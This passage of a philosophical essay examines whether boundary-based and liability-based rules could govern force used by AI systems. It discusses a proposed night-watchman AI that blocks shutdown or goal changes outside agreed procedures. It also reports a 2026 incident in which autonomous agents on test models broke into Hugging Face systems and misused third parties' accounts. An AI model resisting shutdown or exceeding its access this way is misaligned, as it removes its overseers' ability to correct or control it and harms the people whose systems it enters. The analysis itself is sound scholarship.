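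Neyman suggests that a panel of people or AI systems could settle unclear cases, or that the system could work out what such a panel would agree to. He also accepts that the founders might have to make political exceptions, such as one that allowed China to invade Taiwan. Such an exception might be worth making if no agreement were possible without it. But it could not give China's soldiers a right to attack, and it would not take away the right of people in Taiwan to defend themselves.

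Neyman's night watchman would also prevent people from shutting it down or changing its goals except through procedures agreed in advance. Some people who tried to switch it off might want to start a war, while others might reasonably believe that it had become dangerous. On most theories of liability, either group would lose protection against force only if switching it off threatened, or at least seemed to threaten, somebody's rights, not merely because they had broken the agreed procedure.

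### Where the proposals stand in 2026

Most of the work on boundaries dates from 2022 to 2024. Dalrymple's plan had about £50 million of British government money, which he managed as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that AI had advanced so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and work instead on a broader set of mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that it will now apply these tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has since handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and remains as an adviser (ARIA, 2026).

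Dalrymple's own views have also changed. In a *Dialogue* on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, he says the most efficient way for AI systems to gain strategic abilities turns out to involve learning basically all human concepts. He thinks this makes it much easier than he had expected to get them to behave well. *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, describes his turn from formal verification towards moral realism and coalitions of aligned AIs. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov calls Dalrymple's recent writings strange and under-discussed, given how well he understood the dangers of AI and how complete his earlier plan was.

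If Dalrymple's current view is right, AI systems may not need a minimal morality based on boundaries. They could learn from people that the jealous attacker's victim may use force against him and that he may not use force against her. But people disagree about the innocent twin, the careful driver and the woman falling down the well, so learning human concepts would not by itself determine what a system should do in those cases.

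## Whether a theory of liability makes a separate exception unnecessary

Robert Nozick considers a version of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he pictures a line around each person and asks when others may cross it. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal but are not part of the goal. Someone who made them part of the goal would try to minimise the total number of violations, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Suppose a mob will kill people and burn buildings in part of a town unless someone punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Punishing him might minimise violations, but a side constraint forbids it.

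Nozick's side constraints can forbid aggression and still allow force against aggressors such as the jealous attacker. The attacker has a line around him too, but it doesn't rule out defensive force because Nozick draws these lines in "moral space", and a person's rights determine where they fall. Nozick admits that he has not worked out what to say about innocent threats, such as the woman in the well, and thinks that any view built on non-aggression must eventually deal with them.

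Critch's boundaries are causal rather than moral, so his followers cannot adopt Nozick's answer unchanged. A theory of liability can make a separate exception for defence unnecessary, but only if designers first replace the rule against crossing boundaries with a rule against violating rights, and only for attackers who are liable under the theory. Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin have not argued for this answer. Unattributed arguments from here on are original analysis.

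### Crossing a boundary and violating a right

A theory of liability helps to answer the moral question of whether shooting a man violates his rights, but it doesn't change the physical fact that the bullet enters his chest. If the jealous attacker is liable, the person he attacks violates none of his rights by shooting him. The bullet still crosses his boundary, just as it would if he had been walking past. No theory of liability could therefore help a system instructed never to cross a boundary. Its designers would still have to add "except in defence against an unjust attack".

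Critch's formula for infiltration has the same limitation, since it has no term for who endangered whom. Designers who followed Lakin in calling all infiltration a "violation" might mistake a system that avoids crossing boundaries for one that respects rights.

The changed rule would also cover wrongs that cross no boundary. If villagers have a right to their harvest, a raider who burns it violates their rights, even though Dalrymple thinks burning it pierces nobody's boundary.

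### Whether the exception has only moved

A sceptic could object that a theory of liability only moves the exception into a definition. The rule "never cross a boundary, except to stop an unjust attack" permits the same force as the rule "never violate a right", if unjust attackers are defined as having no right against the force that stops them. Designers have to describe unjust attacks in both cases, and this is no easier to do in a definition than in an exception.

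The sceptic is right that a theory of liability must still explain when an attacker loses protection against force. This complaint is most damaging to a specificationist who says only that people have a right not to be killed wrongly. It is less damaging to theories that set independent conditions for liability, such as whether the attacker is of sound mind and in control of his actions, because we can assess those conditions without first deciding whether anyone may shoot him.

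However, the two rules have different implications after the shot. If an exception permits the system to override the attacker's right, he may still, like the workman on the side-track, have a claim to compensation and perhaps a permission to fight back. Designers who relied on an exception would need further rules to remove these.

It is also hard to write an exception that does not permit force against the victim. Suppose the system may cross someone's boundary only to stop that person from crossing somebody else's. Once the victim raises her gun to defend herself, she is about to cross the attacker's boundary, so the exception permits the system to shoot her. Designers could limit the exception to people who are about to cross a boundary unjustly. But a threat is unjust only if the person facing it still has a right against it. The system needs a theory of liability to determine whether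 the attacker has that right, so a workable exception has to include such a theory and is not an alternative to it.

To apply that theory, the system needs to know what happened before the confrontation. If it first observes the scene when a woman is already aiming a gun at a man, it cannot tell from their positions which of them is the attacker. It has to start from a time when both had their ordinary rights and trace events forward.

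Another exception remains, because a rule against violating rights still permits any infringement that is justified as the lesser evil. If designers made the rule stricter, so that it said "never infringe a right", they would need no exception for the jealous attacker, but they would have to add one for the trolley case or let the five people die.

### Four rules and three cases

Designers could give an AI system any of four rules. The first is never to cross a boundary. The second is to minimise the total number of crossings, which is close to a task that Lakin's post *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* attributes to Dalrymple. The third is Dalrymple's night-watchman formula, which scores an outcome by how intact the worst-off person is. The fourth forbids violating rights and includes a theory of liability.

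Suppose there are three cases. In the first, a culpable attacker is about to kill one person, and the system can stop him only by killing him. The second is the same, except that he is about to kill two people. In the third, he is also about to kill two people, but the system can stop him only by dropping a gate across his path, which will leave the attacker unhurt but crush a bystander to death. Assume that in each case the system knows these facts, every death counts as one equally serious crossing, and nobody else is in danger.

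| Rule | Kill the attacker to save one | Kill the attacker to save two | Kill a bystander to save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross a boundary | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Minimise total crossings | Indifferent | Required | Required |
| Maximise the worst-off person's intactness | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Never violate rights, with liability | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

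Only the rule with liability gives different answers in the last two columns. Under the others, it makes no difference whether the system kills the attacker or a bystander. Minimising crossings gives the right answer about defending two people, but it also requires the system to kill the bystander, for the same reason that a utilitarian about rights would punish the innocent man to calm the mob.

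Adding liability to a rule that minimises does not protect the bystander. If the system counts violations instead of crossings, killing the attacker counts as zero, so the system must defend the victims in the first two cases. But killing the bystander is one violation and prevents two, so the system must do that as well. If designers add liability to the night-watchman formula, the system also defends the victims against the attacker, but it remains indifferent about the bystander. To protect him as well, designers need both liability and Nozick's idea that a right limits what the system may do.

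The word "forbidden" in the last cell assumes that saving two people is not enough to justify killing one who is not liable. If dropping the gate would save a thousand people, many would say the system may infringe the bystander's right. Like a rule against crossings, this rule permits the system to stand by, so designers who want it to defend people have to give it that task and use the rule to limit how it does so.

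Designers could borrow a test from Bowen and Goodrich. Alma is about to do something seriously wrong, and you can stop her only by harming her or by doing equal harm to Bea, who is not involved. If harming Alma were justified merely as the lesser evil, you would have no reason to harm her rather than Bea, but surely you should. Perhaps this is only because harming Bea would mean using her, so they change the case. Now you stop the wrong by throwing a bomb, which injures one of the women as a side effect. It still seems that you should throw it where it will injure Alma. A system that minimised boundary crossings would have no basis for choosing between the two women, and it would injure Bea if her injury were slightly smaller.

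### What the system would have to know

In the table, the system knows that the attacker is culpable. How much it would need to know in practice depends on which theory of liability its designers choose.

| Account | What makes the attacker liable | What the system must learn about his mind |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | He will otherwise violate the victim's right | Nothing |
| Responsibility | He is morally responsible for an unjust threat | Whether he is of sound mind, in control and aware of the danger |
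| Culpability | He is to blame for the threat | What he believes and intends, and whether he has an excuse |
| Moral status | He treats the victim as if she lacked a right that she has | What his evidence is, and whether it would permit the act if he knew she had the right |

The causal account is the easiest to apply, because the system only has to identify the threat and check that the person facing it has a right against it. Even this can be difficult when many people contribute. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub and pays 110 helpers to pour in a litre of water each. A hundred litres would drown her. If the system tested the helpers one at a time, it would find that removing any one of them made no difference, and conclude that none of them is liable. Yet it seems permissible for her to kill at least one of them if she has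 to.

The other accounts require facts about the attacker's beliefs, control and intentions, all of which lie inside his boundary. The system can learn about them from what he says and does, but a perfect boundary would let nothing else out. A murderer and a deluded man who moved and spoke in the same way would then look identical. A device that read the difference directly from their brains would cause the outward leak that Critch calls exfiltration. A system that respects people's boundaries more strictly can therefore find out less about who has lost protection.

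It may have to act on probabilities instead. Suppose a man will certainly kill a stranger unless the system kills him, and let q be the probability that he is responsible for what he is doing, and so liable. Count the stranger's death as a loss of 1 and the killing of someone who is not liable as a loss of w, and ignore the death of a liable attacker. The expected loss is (1 − q)w if the system kills him and 1 if it does nothing. Killing him is therefore better only if

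q > 1 − 1/w.

If w is 10, the system must be more than 90 per cent sure that he is responsible. That requirement is separate from the question of how sure a defender must be that there is an attack at all, where base rates matter.

Suppose 95 per cent of people who attack strangers with knives are responsible for what they do. On the responsibility account, a system with no other information about an attacker would be permitted to kill him to save the stranger. If hospital records then showed that he had recently been psychotic, and the probability that he was responsible fell to 50 per cent, the system would have to let the stranger die. This result is uncomfortable for the account, because a well-informed system would leave some victims without the protection that a police officer who had not seen the records could give them. On the causal account the records make no difference. That may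 make it the easiest theory to apply, but it does not show that the theory is correct about who has lost a right.

### Innocent threats and help for strangers

If the system is sure that the man is deluded and can stop him only by killing him, every account except the causal one fails to justify doing so, just as in the police officer's case, and the system must let the stranger die.

The gap is much smaller when the system has less harmful means. If a death counts as 100 units of harm and a broken arm as 10, and a lesser-evil justification requires preventing ten times the harm inflicted, the system may break the deluded man's arm to save a life, even if he keeps all his rights. Better nonlethal ways of restraining people would therefore make it less important to decide whether innocent threats are liable.

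But the same reasoning would permit the system to break a bystander's arm. In a version of the test with Alma and Bea, the system could save the stranger by breaking either the deluded man's arm or the bystander's. Most people would want it to break the deluded man's, even if the injury were only a side effect in both cases. On the responsibility account, neither man is liable, so liability gives no reason to choose one over the other. Either the deluded man is liable to some harm after all, or people who would otherwise kill someone have a stronger duty to bear harm than bystanders do, as Frowe believes. A system that only sorted people into "liable" and "not liable" would miss this difference.

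An agent-relative prerogative would not justify a public system in using force. The night watchman is not in danger itself, and it has no closer tie to the person at the bottom of the well than to the woman falling towards him, since both are its citizens. Vallentyne's conditions would let the victim authorise a stranger to use force, but this is because force that meets those conditions does not wrong the woman, not because the stranger has a reason to be partial.

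A personal AI system might be different, since you could tell it to fire the ray gun for you. As with human helpers, the falling woman could give the same order to hers, and whoever had the faster system would survive. A society that allowed this would give its richest members the best chance of surviving accidents that were nobody's fault. Designers would also have good reason to deny the system any prerogative on its own behalf, because such a prerogative would permit it to put its own continued existence ahead of somebody's life.

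### The owner of a hijacked computer

A system can also correctly identify a threat but misidentify the person behind it. Suppose someone secretly takes over a woman's home computer and uses it to attack a hospital's network, endangering the patients. The system traces the attack to her address. She has done nothing except own a computer, so she is neither responsible nor to blame. Even the causal account does not clearly make her liable, because her computer, rather than she herself, will harm the patients. In that respect she is more like the owner of a stolen car than the woman in the well.

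The system may still disable the computer, which has no rights of its own. This infringes the owner's property right, but so did taking the steak from the freezer, and somebody can pay her for the damage. The system does not need to know who is behind the attack. It would need to know much more if the same computer controlled the ventilator that keeps her alive, because disabling the computer would kill an innocent person. The fact that the attack came from her address would not justify that.

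The source of an attack can take time to find, and in a real intrusion in July 2026 it was discovered a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The agents were running on models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July.

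An investigation could also have led to the wrong people. In an update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used other people's accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data. An investigator who traced the activity only as far as either account would have found an owner who, like the woman with the home computer, had taken no part in the attack.

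Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who the intruders were. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Nobody has a right to stay inside someone else's servers, so these steps wronged no one, whether the intruder was a criminal or a misdirected test. A defender needs a theory of liability mainly when the defence reaches beyond the victim's own boundary and harms somebody else. The intrusion was already over when OpenAI found the connection, so it was too late for any defensive harm to prevent it.

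The incident also included a small example of a rule that ignores the difference between attacker and defender. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell investigators from attackers. It had to use an openly available model on its own machines instead. The company says this is not an argument against such safeguards. But filters that check only a request's content have the same weakness as a rule that counts boundary crossings, since the same commands can appear in an attack and in an investigation of it.

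### Wrongs that threaten nobody's rights

So far, the system has looked for liable people by asking who threatens somebody's rights, which Bowen and Goodrich think is too narrow.

One of Bowen and Goodrich's cases is awkward for Dalrymple's idea of letting people permit others to cross their boundaries. A man who used to suffer from migraines consents to being killed as a side effect of sparing a stranger ten hours of migraine. Bowen and Goodrich argue that his consent is valid, so the killer would not wrong him. The killing is still impermissible, because his life is worth far more than the relief. They think a third party may therefore use some force against the killer, though not lethal force. A system that only enforced boundaries would have no reason to intervene, because the man consented to the crossing.

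If they are right, checking whose rights are under threat will not identify everyone who is liable. The system would have to judge which actions are permissible all things considered, which would require something close to a complete morality. Dalrymple turned to boundaries to avoid needing one.

Designers could accept the argument about liability and still tell the system to act only against threats to rights, just as the police do not use force against everyone who behaves badly. The system would then leave some liable people alone, but it would not harm anyone who was not liable. One practical advantage of Bowen and Goodrich's view is that a system using their condition would need no special clause to protect an engineer with a lesser-evil justification for turning the trolley. They hold that nobody becomes liable by acting permissibly, so she would not be liable.

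### Whether such a rule would make an AI system safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving AI systems plausible moral rules would not necessarily make them safe. Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results. Many deontologists put great weight on not harming people, which makes deontology look like a cautious choice. But some philosophers argue from the same concern that it is wrong to have children, since every life contains serious harms and nobody can consent to being born. A powerful AI system that accepted this argument might try to cause human extinction.

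D’Alessandro thinks that a system whose rules governed only its own conduct presumably would not exterminate people to stop them from having children. A theory of liability weakens this protection. If having a child violated the child's rights, a couple trying to conceive would be threatening a serious wrong, and the system might conclude that they were liable to force. Few people accept the premise, but a system that accepted it by mistake might use force against the couple if its rules prohibited only violations, and would leave them alone if its rules prohibited it from ever crossing a boundary.

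A more ordinary mistake could have a similar effect. Bowen and Goodrich discuss a 17-year-old whose summer job at a zoo requires her to kill half of its healthy pigs to feed the other half. Animal activists can save the pigs only by killing her. Most people think she is not liable to be killed, but a system that gave pigs the same right to life as people might classify her as liable. If a system uses liability to decide whom it may harm, an error about who has which rights can lead it to target innocent people.

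The wording of the constraint matters too. D'Alessandro points out that a rule such as "ensure that you do not kill innocent people" could lead a system to minimise the number of innocent people it expects to kill over its existence. Several philosophers, including Otsuka, hold that a person should violate some rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating more later. A system that expected someone to misuse it for a massacre might then kill a few innocent people today to prevent the massacre. Designers who want Nozick's kind of constraint would have to specify that it applies to each action at the time, whatever the system expects to do later.

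Adding a strict ban on harm does not solve the problem either. D'Alessandro notes that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a system forbidden to take any such risk could do nothing. If the system may instead take any action that is safe enough, the ban gives it no guidance when none of its options are, and it would have no reason to choose an action that would kill a thousand people over one that would kill everyone.

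He suggests that libertarian theories like Nozick's may avoid some of these dangers, but he also mentions the worry about a hobbyist who engineers deadly viruses in his garage. Liability handles this case better than a simple rule about boundaries. The virus has not entered anyone's body before it escapes, but the hobbyist may already be responsible for an unjust threat, in which case the system could destroy his equipment before anybody falls ill.

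D'Alessandro would put safety before morality when the risk of catastrophe is large enough, partly because we can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction. A similar argument might apply to force against individuals. Designers could use a theory of liability to decide whom the system may restrain or disarm, and forbid it to kill anyone on purpose. The system could then release and compensate anyone it had wrongly restrained. But if only lethal force could save someone like the jealous attacker's victim, the system would have to let the victim die, even when it was certain that the attacker had no right against being killed.
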